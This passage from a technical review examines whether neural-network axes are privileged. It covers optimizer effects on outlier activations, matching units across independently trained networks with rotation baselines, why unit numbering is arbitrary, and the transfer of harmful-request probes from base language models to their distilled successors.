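| Llama 2 | 170.0 | 181.2 | 169.5 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam produced most of the effect. In the Llama 2 model, it had an effect only when the softmax was changed too, so the two phenomena seem to interact there. The symmetry argument doesn't explain this, because softmax receives the stream only through weight matrices and can't favour any of the stream's coordinates.

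Adam's dependence on the stored axes can also speed up training. Maes and colleagues trained networks with Adam after randomly rotating the whole space of weights. This slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%, but had little effect on a ResNet-50. In GPT-2, the averages of squared gradients became more alike after the rotation, so Adam had less variation to adapt to.

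How much a rotation harms training depends on which weights it mixes. Mixing only weights that lead to the same output neuron did no significant harm. A rotation computed from the gradients and updated every 200 steps worked better than the standard axes. Elhage and colleagues probably saw no slowdown because they rotated only the coordinates of the stream, whereas a global rotation mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network. Adam can therefore benefit from the way weights are stored even when the stream has no outliers.

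### What Muon predicts

Muon, an optimizer introduced in late 2024, keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradients as a matrix M, finds the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the direction of the step. The step is therefore equally strong in every direction in which M is nonzero. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) cites a 16-billion-parameter language model trained with Muon that matched a run with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, using about half the compute.

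Rotating the rows and columns of M with orthogonal matrices L and R gives

LMR = (LU)Σ(VᵀR)

LUΣVᵀR is a singular value decomposition of the rotated matrix, because LU still has orthonormal columns and VᵀR still has orthonormal rows. Muon drops Σ and takes the step LUVᵀR, which is the original step UVᵀ with the same rotation applied. In practice Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, and Singh shows that this approximation also commutes with rotation.

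Muon doesn't commute with every rotation of the weights. Its result depends on how the weights are arranged into rows and columns. For example, Muon turns the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) into the identity, but if we store the same four numbers as the single row (3, 0, 0, 1), the step becomes (0.95, 0, 0, 0.32). Qing and Li stress this dependence for convolutional layers, whose weights have no natural matrix form. But rotating the residual stream only rotates the rows or columns of each weight matrix, and the proof covers this case.

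If Muon trains every matrix, normalisation uses a single scale factor, and the initial weights favour no direction, the residual stream should therefore have no privileged basis, and its excess kurtosis should be close to 0. The hidden units of the MLP layers would still have a privileged basis because of their activation functions.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. Their practical concern was quantization, which stores each number with only a few bits. One extreme value can stretch the range so far that all the ordinary values round to nearly the same number. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

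| Optimizer | Scale factors in normalisation | Extra projection for embeddings | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, but Adam for embeddings | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon, but Adam for embeddings | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, but Adam for embeddings | One for all | No | 67 |
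| Muon, but Adam for embeddings | One for all | Yes | 0.04 |

People who use Muon commonly train the embeddings with Adam, and this recipe barely reduced the outliers. The embeddings feed directly into the stream, so Adam can still single out the stream's axes through them. The extra projection, a learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream, separates their coordinates much as the rotations of Elhage and colleagues do. Only the model with all three changes had an excess kurtosis near zero, and its excess kurtosis stayed low in a longer run on a trillion tokens.

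The results fit the prediction, but they don't isolate Muon's contribution. Park and colleagues don't report a model that combines Adam with both of the other changes, or one that uses Muon throughout with a single scale factor. Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with Adam and a single scale factor, and it had a kurtosis of 140. Adam would therefore probably still produce outliers, but their model was smaller and had a different design.

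### Whether the outliers do useful work

A rival explanation is that outliers, or unusually large values, come from the architecture. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers during training with 4-bit numbers. Early on, roughly between steps 400 and 5,400, the outliers moved between channels. Later they settled in a few fixed channels.

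Dong and colleagues trace the outliers to several operations. One is softmax, because an attention head can give an irrelevant token almost no weight only by making its score much lower than the other tokens' scores. Another is SwiGLU, an MLP design that multiplies two functions of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that outliers have a function. They let the network scale the other coordinates up or down by changing a single value. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them, so one huge value shrinks all the others. If 999 coordinates again have a typical size of 1 and the last is 100, the root mean square is about 3.3, and normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.3.

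The learned scale factors support this reading. In one of their models, where coordinate 304 was the outlier, most scale factors in the normalisation layers were close to 1, but the factor for coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004. In the example, normalisation would reduce the outlier from 100 to about 30, and a factor of 0.004 would then reduce it to 0.12, so the outlier would determine how much the other coordinates are scaled but have a value near zero afterwards.

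Qiu and colleagues also intervened on the outliers in models with 2 billion parameters. In the baseline, the largest activation was about 6,000 and the final loss was 1.964. Limiting activations to 100 made training diverge, and limiting them to 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. When they replaced the normalisation layers with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216 and training worked only at a much lower learning rate.

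Qiu and colleagues then gave the network another way to rescale its activations, by multiplying each normalised coordinate by a learned gate between 0 and 1. In a model whose attention already had such gates, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss, even though the optimizer was still Adam. A single gate shared by all coordinates reduced the outliers about as much, as we would expect if the outliers serve to set one overall scale. They say they don't know why networks need this rescaling.

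These experiments are good evidence that large values can be useful, but they don't explain why the values lie on single coordinates. The root mean square depends only on a vector's length, so a component of 100 spread evenly over all coordinates would shrink the rest of the vector just as much. The separate scale factors may explain why single coordinates are favored. A factor of 0.004 can suppress an outlier on one coordinate, but no set of factors can remove a spread-out component without shrinking everything else. This would also explain why separate factors brought the outliers back in models trained with OrthoAdam. But it's only a plausible account, because the weight matrices that follow could cancel a component in any direction.

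The models without outliers are also consistent with the rescaling account. The largest GPT-2 model of Kaul and colleagues, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 13.3 with both of their changes and 13.4 without them. The changes reduced the average peak activation after the first token from 7,051 to 132. However, a component of 7,051 spread evenly over 2,000 coordinates, a typical width for such a model, would add only about 158 to each. A model with a low peak and low kurtosis could therefore still have a large component that points between the axes and does the rescaling.

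Park and colleagues observed something similar inside the attention heads. Their model without outliers still attended heavily to the first tokens, but the large query and key values were spread over many channels.

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Rescaling may explain why a network needs large outlier activations, while Adam and the separate scale factors explain why these lie on single axes. Limiting the size of the activations harmed training, but rotating the stream so that the outliers no longer lay on single axes did not.

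### A large coordinate need not mean anything

Kurtosis depends only on the sizes of coordinates, not on what they represent. A coordinate that equals 20 for every input raises the kurtosis of every activation vector, but it can't be used to distinguish a snake from a rope. The observed outliers may be close to this case. Kaul and colleagues found the same outlier channels whatever the input was, and suspect that these channels are by-products of the optimizer that represent nothing. Qiu and colleagues believe that the outliers have a function but don't carry information about particular inputs.

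A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out meaningful coordinates. If each coordinate in a layer represents one feature, and the features vary independently and follow normal distributions of equal variance, the layer's kurtosis is 3 even though every axis has a clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because they expect most features to be zero for most inputs.

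Testing whether an axis is meaningful requires comparing it with known concepts, as Godfrey and colleagues did with network dissection. Kurtosis can't replace that comparison. An outlier coordinate could at most serve as a landmark, which could be found in a new network by looking for the largest values. But that search would be an alignment step, and it would identify only one of the stream's many axes.

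## Whether the same axes recur in independently trained networks

Activation functions, Adam and separate scale factors can each make some axes of a network special, but two networks that both have special axes could still have entirely different units on them. Researchers look for shared units by comparing the columns of the two networks' activation tables.

### Matching units by correlation

The usual first step is to correlate every unit in one network with every unit in the other, over the same inputs. Correlation ignores a unit's mean and scale, so two networks agree in axes, apart from constant shifts, if every unit has its own partner with a correlation of 1. For networks A and B in the running example, the correlations are:

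| | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| A's second unit | −0.77 | 0.67 |

One-to-one matching pairs each unit in A with a different unit in B to maximize the average correlation. Here, pairing first with first and second with second gives an average of 0.60, and the other pairing gives 0.03, so the score is 0.60. Between A and C, the score is 1.

Semi-matching drops the requirement that partners be different. Both of A's units then choose B's second unit, and the score rises to 0.75.

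Two layers of 512 units each can be paired one-to-one in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, but a computer can quickly find the pairing with the highest total correlation. Khosla and Williams explain this by comparing the units to warehouses. Each warehouse in one network ships one load, each warehouse in the other receives one, and the value of a shipment is the correlation between the two units it connects. Standard methods can easily find a plan with the highest total value if loads may be split. At least one of the best plans splits no loads, so it is also a one-to-one pairing.

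When the networks have different widths, splitting becomes necessary. Khosla and Williams call the result soft matching. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, the score is the largest possible value of

Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where the shares Pᵢⱼ can't be negative, every unit in the first network sends out 1/D₁ in total, and every unit in the second receives 1/D₂. D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of units. With equal widths, this gives the same score as one-to-one matching.

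Semi-matching also works for layers of different widths, but it favours wide ones. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three others, network Z has all six, and no two units in Z are correlated. Semi-matching pairs each unit in X and Y with its copy in Z, so both networks score a perfect 1 against Z, although they score 0 against each other. Soft matching assigns half of each X unit's weight to its copy in Z and the other half to unrelated units, so X scores 0.5 against Z.

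### The rotation test

B has neither of A's units, despite the fairly high score of 0.60. The best of several candidates usually has some correlation with the target, especially if the networks have similar geometry. Suppose two networks have exactly the same geometry, with activations spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The best of 1,000 randomly oriented axes would have a correlation of about 0.33 with a typical unit, ignoring the sign.

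The rotation test measures how much of the matching score between two networks comes from their axes. Researchers compute the score, apply a random rotation to one network, and compute it again. Rotation leaves the geometry and the number of axes unchanged, so if the score falls, the original axes were better aligned with the other network than arbitrary axes would be. In the running example, rotating C by 53 degrees lowers its match with A from 1 to 0.60.

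Khosla and Williams also apply partial rotations. Any rotation Q turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, and Qᵅ turns each plane by a fraction α of its angle. At α = 0 the network keeps its native basis, and at α = 1 the rotation is complete. They expect the score to stay the same as α grows if the basis is arbitrary, and to fall if networks converge on similar units.

A second reference point is the rotation that gives the highest matching score. Finding it is an alignment step. Rotating B's activations back by 53 degrees raises the match with A from 0.60 to 1. If two networks shared all their axes, no rotation could improve on the match in the native basis.

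The test doesn't require knowing what the units stand for. A unit could recur in every network without matching any concept people have a name for.

### Convolutional networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the first detailed comparison of this kind. They trained four image classifiers similar to AlexNet from different seeds, with ImageNet accuracies of 58.6% to 58.9%, and matched their units layer by layer. Semi-matched correlations for the 96 units in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some units had almost perfect counterparts, while others seemed to be specific to one network.

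For most units, one-to-one matching and semi-matching chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks devote different numbers of units to the same subspace. If one network covers human faces with six units and the other with five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) have since proposed a *Partial Soft-Matching Distance* for networks in which only some units correspond.)

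The average match was best in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share many low-dimensional subspaces but not "the specific basis vectors learned". They had no rotated baseline, so they couldn't tell whether the partial matches exceeded what similar geometry alone would produce.

Khosla and Williams supplied that baseline in 2023. They first applied a random rotation to the weights of AlexNet's first layer. Many of the layer's filters are recognisable edge detectors in the native basis, but almost none are after the rotation. They then applied the rotation test to early and late layers of small image classifiers. The match fell steadily as α increased, whether the networks differed in seed, architecture (ResNet-20 and VGG-16) or training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

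In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested larger networks, training pairs of convolutional networks from different seeds and comparing every convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, so they used only the value at the central position and counted each filter as one unit. They computed the correlations on images that weren't used to find the matching. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across each network's layers. The last two columns show how far the native score exceeded the rotated one in any single layer.

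| Network | Native basis (ImageNet) | After random rotation (ImageNet) | Excess over rotated score (ImageNet) | Excess over rotated score (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% | −3% to 35% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% | 6% to 64% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% | 2% to 35% |

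The percentages that Kapoor and colleagues call drops must be relative to the rotated score, because a positive score can't drop by 202% and stay positive. A native score 202% above the rotated one means that rotation removed about two thirds of the match. In one layer of the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, rotation slightly improved the match, but the native basis did better nearly everywhere else. Rotation also lowered the average match by 15% in a pair of ResNet-50 networks trained without labels.

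The matching scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. The best rotation gave clearly higher scores, almost as high as those from an arbitrary linear map. The networks therefore share much of their geometry and some of their units, but a good deal of what they share isn't aligned with individual units.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to networks trained on other natural sensory input and compared them with brains. The axes recurred across networks with different architectures and training objectives. The researchers also report advantages of the native axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

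### Vision transformers

Kapoor and colleagues found no such effect in the class token of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The class token is a vector that collects information about the whole image. Its matching scores before and after rotation were statistically indistinguishable across layers.

They attribute the difference to the activation function. After a ReLU, no activation is negative. Suppose a rotation or reflection Q maps one network's activations onto another's, and the activations fill the whole non-negative region. Then Q can't have negative entries. Its rows must also be perpendicular, which for non-negative rows means that no two are nonzero in the same column, so Q must be a permutation. Transformers use GELU, which produces some negative values, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

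The argument isn't decisive even for ReLU, because real activations don't fill the whole region. If all of them lie near the direction (1, 1), a small rotation keeps every value positive. GELU doesn't convincingly explain the transformer result either, since it allows fewer exact changes of coordinates than ReLU. The class token's vector belongs to the residual stream, where no activation function acts on the coordinates, and this probably matters more. The test may also have been too weak to detect a small effect, and later work on language models did find one in the residual stream.

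### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested 12 language models from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba isn't a transformer but a state-space model, which processes text without attention. The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

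The researchers ran the same 627 sentences through each model and averaged the residual-stream activations over the words of each sentence. They compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, giving 12 pairs. For each pair, they used 60% of the sentences to match every unit in one model to the unit in the other with the highest absolute correlation, then measured the correlation between matched units on a separate 20%. They did this in both directions, averaged the results over four depths, and repeated the test with 10 random rotations.

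| Comparison | Average correlation of matched units |
|---|---|
| Native basis, all 12 pairs | 0.27 |
| After random rotation, all 12 pairs | 0.25 |
| Native basis, two seeds of Pythia-160M | 0.30 |

The difference was 0.021 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. It was positive in all 12 pairs and almost the same at every depth. The two seeds of Pythia-160M matched better overall than any other pair, but their score fell by about as much as the others' after rotation. Sharing an architecture and training data thus improved the overall match without noticeably increasing the advantage of the native axes over rotated ones.

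The matching procedure is a semi-matching, which favours wide models, but this can't explain the difference because the rotated model has the same number of axes as the original.

Outliers could be a more serious problem. Suppose that one of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation 20 times that of the others and is unrelated to the target model. In the native basis it affects only one unit, but a random rotation spreads it over all the axes, where it makes up about 29% of the variance and lowers their correlations with the target model by about 15%. The score would then fall by more than de Varda and colleagues observed, even if no unit recurred. They excluded the first token of each sentence because its huge activations inflated the results, and they standardised every unit. These two steps should remove most of the effect.

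The second reference point was the best rotation that De Varda and colleagues could find by gradient descent, starting from the native basis. It scored much higher than the native basis in every pair, and a better search could only have raised that score. They call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

They also replaced the second model with linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. This tests whether the axes have a recognisable meaning, not whether they recur across networks.

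| Feature | Native minus rotated score | Models with a positive difference | Score with one rotation for all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

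The high scores in the last column are partly explained by the small number of targets. The five rows contain only 23 separate targets and each model has hundreds of axes, so one rotation can align a different axis with almost every target, as long as the directions that predict the targets are nearly perpendicular. In that case, the last column mostly measures how well a linear readout can predict each feature. The comparison between two models is more demanding because one rotation has to match hundreds of target units at once.

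According to de Varda and colleagues, the native basis is much closer to the best rotation in the vision and hearing networks of Khosla and colleagues than in language models. They suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same units for many purposes. The layers also differ, because de Varda and colleagues studied only the residual stream, where the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi doesn't predict matching units. They suspect that the Adam optimizer is partly responsible, and that some coordinates of the stream inherit their tuning from a few MLP units that feed them.

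### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the linguistic features from the activations at each layer of each model, then measured the kurtosis of the regression weights to see how they were distributed across units. In every model, a few units carried more of the weight in the native basis than after any of the random rotations.

The native and rotated bases differ in how many units someone would need to find. The readouts aren't necessarily more accurate in the native basis, because rotation doesn't change the predictions of ridge regression, apart from the effect of standardising the units. But the experiment fitted a new readout to each model, so it doesn't show that the important units in one model have counterparts in another.

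### When the axes become special

To find out whether the effect comes from training, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two in each pair differed only in their seed. Before training, the native score exceeded the rotated one by 0.003 on average, not significantly different from zero. After 143,000 steps the difference was 0.014. It grew in all five sizes, mostly after about 30,000 steps, and was still growing when training ended.

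Geometry seems to converge much earlier, at least in vision. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all of the agreement measured with Procrustes between their convolutional networks appeared within the first of 80 passes through ImageNet, long before accuracy levelled off. They infer that most of this agreement comes from the input data and the architecture rather than the final solution to the task.

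### Wider networks don't match better

Brown and colleagues interpreted matched units very differently. Their experiments began with the question of why wider networks merge better. If researchers reorder one network's units to match another's and then average the two sets of weights, the merged network usually has a higher error than either original, but the increase shrinks as the networks get wider. In earlier work, the increase fell below 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but stayed large on ImageNet. One explanation is that wide networks contain nearly the same units.

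Independently trained networks must eventually share the same axes as they get wider. An infinitely wide network contains every unit that its initial weights could produce, so two such networks are the same up to the order of their units. But the width required could be impractically large. If units were random directions in 100 dimensions, a layer would need about 10³⁷ of them before a typical unit had a partner in the other network with a correlation of 0.9.

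Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times the standard width. As width increased, the error from merging each pair by averaging fell, as expected, but the correlation between matched units, averaged over all layers, stayed almost constant and well below 1.

Their explanation is that wide networks tolerate noise. When they averaged a trained network with a random one of the same overall weight size, the loss of accuracy also shrank with width, even though the random network couldn't have contributed any matching units. A successful merge is therefore weak evidence that two networks share the same axes.

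Brown and colleagues then found that, at every width except the narrowest, pairs of untrained networks had better-matched units than pairs of trained ones. They took this as evidence against convergence at the level of single neurons.

### Why both findings can be right

The rotation test compares a network with a rotated copy that has the same geometry, so only the axes can account for a difference in score. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't isolate the axes, because the untrained network also has a different geometry, which can raise the matching score by itself. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 random axes had a correlation of about 0.33 with a typical unit when the activations filled 100 dimensions. If they filled only 10, the correlation would be about 0.86. Untrained networks may match well for this reason if their activations vary mainly with a few simple properties,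 such as brightness.

Suppose two untrained networks score 0.5 on how well their single units match, and still score 0.5 after one of them is rotated. After training, they score 0.4 in the native basis and 0.3 after rotation. Training has lowered the match between single units, as Brown and colleagues found, but it has also made the native axes match better than arbitrary ones.

Something like this happened in the Pythia models. In the four larger sizes, the matching score peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then dropped and only partly recovered. The rotated score rose and fell in the same way, while the small difference between the two scores slowly grew. In the two largest models, the geometry became more similar throughout training, so a falling matching score doesn't mean that the networks are becoming less alike overall.

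Studies still disagree about whether trained or untrained networks match better. Kapoor and colleagues found that trained pairs matched better on all their measures, including one-to-one matching, so it can't be a general rule that untrained networks match better. Their networks were larger than the standard ResNet-20, they trained on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-100, and they sampled only one position in the image. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

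The result for language models also shows that a very reliable effect can be small. De Varda and colleagues report p = 0.0005 for the 12 pairs, the smallest value their test can give with that many. The native basis did better in every pair, and the p-value would have been the same if the margin had been 0.0001 each time. The pairs aren't fully independent, since they all include a Pythia-160M model. The later experiment with five sizes of Pythia makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to that model, but the effect is still only about 0.02.

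### What a matched unit is worth to a readout

Even when every unit in a new network is matched to its best partner in the old one, the correlation between partners limits how well a readout that depends on a single unit works. The table assumes normally distributed activations. The second-to-last column is for a yes/no detector that splits the inputs in half, and the last is for one that fires for 1% of inputs.

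| Correlation | Where it occurs | Variance captured | Same answer as the original | Share of the original's rare inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Lowest layer of ResNet-18 | 4% | 56% | 3% |
| 0.25 | Language models, after rotation | 6% | 58% | 4% |
| 0.27 | Language models, native basis | 7% | 59% | 5% |
| 0.80 | Highest layer of VGG-19 | 64% | 80% | 37% |

Suppose a detector reads one unit, and snakes are the 1% of inputs that set it off. If the detector were moved to the matching unit in another network, it would miss about 95% of the snakes in the language models and about 63% in the best-matched convolutional layer. These detectors also have an advantage over a fixed readout, because matching and rescaling each unit uses data from the new network.

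An average correlation can hide a few units that match very well. If 5% of units had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest had 0.24, the average would still be 0.27, and a readout that used one of the well-matched units would transfer well. Li and colleagues found this kind of wide spread in the first layer of their networks.

Combining units can also help if they carry the same information. Suppose 25 matched units each correlate at 0.27 with the presence of a snake and are otherwise independent. Their average correlates with it at about 0.81. If each unit correlated at only 0.25, the level after a random rotation, the average would still correlate at about 0.79. In this case, almost all of the benefit comes from the shared geometry and the matching step, and very little from the native axes.

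Anyone with enough data to match all of the new network's units could instead fit a rotation, which in the language models recovers far more of each unit. Matching single units is attractive mainly when data are scarce. Identifying the right unit among 1,000 may take only 10 bits, but in these models that unit captures about 7% of the variance on average.

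## Why matching axes do not settle which neuron is which

Suppose every unit in one network had a partner in another with a correlation of 1. To move a readout from unit 7 of the first network to the second, someone would still have to find unit 7's partner, which is almost never unit 7 of the second network if the two come from independent seeds.

### The reordering argument

Before training, every unit in a hidden layer gets its weights from the same distribution. Any initial set of weights is therefore as likely as the same set with all the incoming and outgoing weights of units 7 and 12 exchanged. The two networks compute the same function, so they make the same errors on the first batch of data, and the gradient for unit 7 in one is the gradient for unit 12 in the other. After the first step of gradient descent, and every later step, the networks still differ only by that swap.

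If unit 7 ends up detecting snakes in one run, unit 12 detects them in its twin. Every run that puts the snake detector on unit 7 therefore has an equally likely twin that puts it on unit 12, so the two positions have the same probability. In symbols, if T is the whole training procedure, w the initial weights and P any reordering of the hidden units,

T(Pw) = P T(w)

Piven, Eitan and colleagues use this property to show that reordering the hidden units does not change the probability distribution of trained weights (*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, 2026).

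Adam has the property too. It treats the axes differently from other directions but treats all the axes alike, and reordering the neurons reorders its running averages along with the weights. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2018) proved the result for fully connected networks after any number of steps of SGD, Adam or RMSProp.

Piven and colleagues note that the argument requires that neither the loss at each step nor the stopping rule depend on how the units are numbered, which is true of standard training. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) points out that this property most likely fails for learned optimizers such as VeLO, which are themselves trained.

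If two networks with D units in a layer agree perfectly in axes, every one-to-one matching between their units is equally likely. The chance that unit 7 in one network matches unit 7 in the other is 1/D, or 0.1% for 1,000 units. On average, one unit in the layer matches the unit with the same number, whatever the layer's width. In about 37% of pairs of networks, none does.

### More data, more training and more width

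The argument doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the number of training steps, so increasing either won't settle which neuron is which. Better training could make the networks' units more alike, even to the point where only one set of units gives the lowest loss. But every ordering of that set would give the same loss, and training would be equally likely to reach any of them.

Very wide networks do become alike. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer as the width and the number of SGD steps grow together. They proved that the distribution of the units' weights converges to the solution of a deterministic equation. In the limit, two independently trained networks therefore contain the same mixture of units. They also proved that the weights of different units become independent.

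Suppose that 3% of the units in this limit respond to snakes. Every network then has the same mixture of units, but unit 7 in each network is a random draw from that mixture. It responds to snakes in 3% of networks, and it does so in both networks for only 0.09% of pairs. A readout that relies on unit 7 to detect snakes would therefore fail in 97% of networks.

### Coordinates set from outside

Unlike the numbering of hidden units, the numbering of inputs and outputs comes from the data. Pixel 7 is the same place in the image for every network, and in language models with the same vocabulary, the same output is the score for "snake". In the first layer's weight matrix, each row belongs to a hidden unit and each column to an input. Tsuchida and colleagues show that reordering the rows leaves the distribution of trained weights unchanged, but reordering the columns generally doesn't. In the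 last layer, the columns belong to hidden units and the rows to outputs, so the columns can be reordered without changing the distribution, but the rows generally can't.

These fixed numbers don't extend to the hidden layers. The output weights for "snake" pick out a direction in the last hidden layer, but that direction differs between networks, so finding it from the new network's weights is an alignment step.

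Convolutional layers index their units by position in the image and by channel, where each channel holds the results of one filter. The positions follow the layout of the image, so the upper left of the layer corresponds to the upper left of the image in every network. Nothing similar fixes the order of the channels. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) extends the reordering argument from the units of ordinary layers to convolutional channels.

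A fixed readout can therefore measure how much activity there is in the upper left corner, but it can't determine whether a snake or a rope caused it. It can also compare two corners by multiplying their activations channel by channel and adding up the products. The sum is the same under any numbering of the channels, because renumbering affects all positions in the same way. A high sum suggests that the corners contain similar things, but doesn't identify them.

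### Frozen layers

Researchers can also give hidden layers a common numbering by sharing some of the weights. Brown and colleagues first considered whether the residual stream might do this by itself, since it runs through the whole network from the input embedding. They doubted it for vision networks, because the early layers can be random without much loss of accuracy, and later layers might then use whatever coordinates those random layers produced. They therefore copied and froze the early blocks, as described earlier.

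The experiments used ConvNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 and vision transformers on ImageNet. The shared blocks lowered the stitching error and raised the correlation between matched units. Only the stitching error tests whether matching units have the same index across networks, because the correlation is computed after the units are reordered for the best match.

In a plain stack of layers, freezing the early layers wouldn't fix the numbering of units in the layers above. Those new units would still start from interchangeable random draws, so the reordering argument would still apply to them. With skip connections, each block adds its output to the vector it received, coordinate by coordinate, so coordinate 7 after the fifth block still contains coordinate 7 from the second. Reordering only the later coordinates would therefore change the function. The hidden units inside each new block remain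 interchangeable, however, so a readout of the residual stream might transfer when a readout of those units would not.

Brown and colleagues tested one part of this explanation by removing the ReLU that follows each addition in a standard ResNet-20. This made the stream completely linear, and the results were similar. Both versions kept their skip connections, so the comparison doesn't show whether freezing would work without them. Width explained some of the success of identity stitching, but making the networks four or eight times wider made little difference to the matched correlation.

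### Networks whose units are not interchangeable

Another approach is to build the differences between units into the architecture. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduced networks that do this. In one design, a mask selects some of each unit's incoming weights and fixes them at random values shared by every network, while training adjusts the rest. Independently trained networks with this design could be interpolated without reordering their units. Successful interpolation alone is weak evidence that the numbering agrees, since wide networks tolerate noise, but here the design also gives a reason to expect agreement.

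Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* when such designs work. They call a layer's neurons identifiable if the same neuron takes on the same feature in every run. Different masks don't guarantee this, because a neuron may be able to recover a missing input from correlated inputs. Identifiability depends on how large the neuron's weights must be to do so.

A version of their example has two neurons and four inputs. Let s and r be the amounts of snake and rope in an image, and let the inputs be (s, 0.1s, r, 0.1r). Masks restrict neuron 1 to the first and last inputs and neuron 2 to the middle two. Neuron 1 then needs a weight of 1 to read the snake and 10 to read the rope, while neuron 2 needs 10 for the snake and 1 for the rope. If neuron 1 reads the snake and neuron 2 the rope, the squared weights add up to 2. If they swap, the sum is 200. Weight decay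 therefore favours the same assignment in every run. If the inputs were instead (s, s, r, r), the sum would be 2 for both assignments, and which neuron reads which object would be arbitrary again, even though the masks still differ.

Fixed random weights also work better when the inputs vary in many directions. Bürgin and colleagues guarantee a minimum difference between any two neurons' fixed weights, counting only the part of the weights that acts on the data. For m neurons and inputs that span k dimensions, this minimum shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/k). With 1,000 neurons, this factor is 0.87 for 100 dimensions and 0.001 for two.

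Making the numbering stable across runs in this way can also limit what the network learns. If the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, the network stays close to one with random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind can't approximate certain functions well.

### Probes carried from a base model to its successors

The reordering argument swaps units in one network but not the other, which is valid only if their initial weights are independent. If both networks start from the same weights, unit 7 starts as the same unit in each, and so does every other direction, whether or not it lies along an axis.

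Language models often have this kind of common origin. A company trains a base model on a large amount of text, then trains it further to produce a chat model or a reasoning model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a fixed readout survives the further training. Tsatsos fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the residual streams of four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on about 800,000 samples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

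Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. He also measured the angle between the directions that separate the two kinds of request in the base model and in its successor. The results for the distilled models were:

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Angle to the distilled model | AUC of the same probe on the distilled model | AUC of a new probe trained there |
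|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
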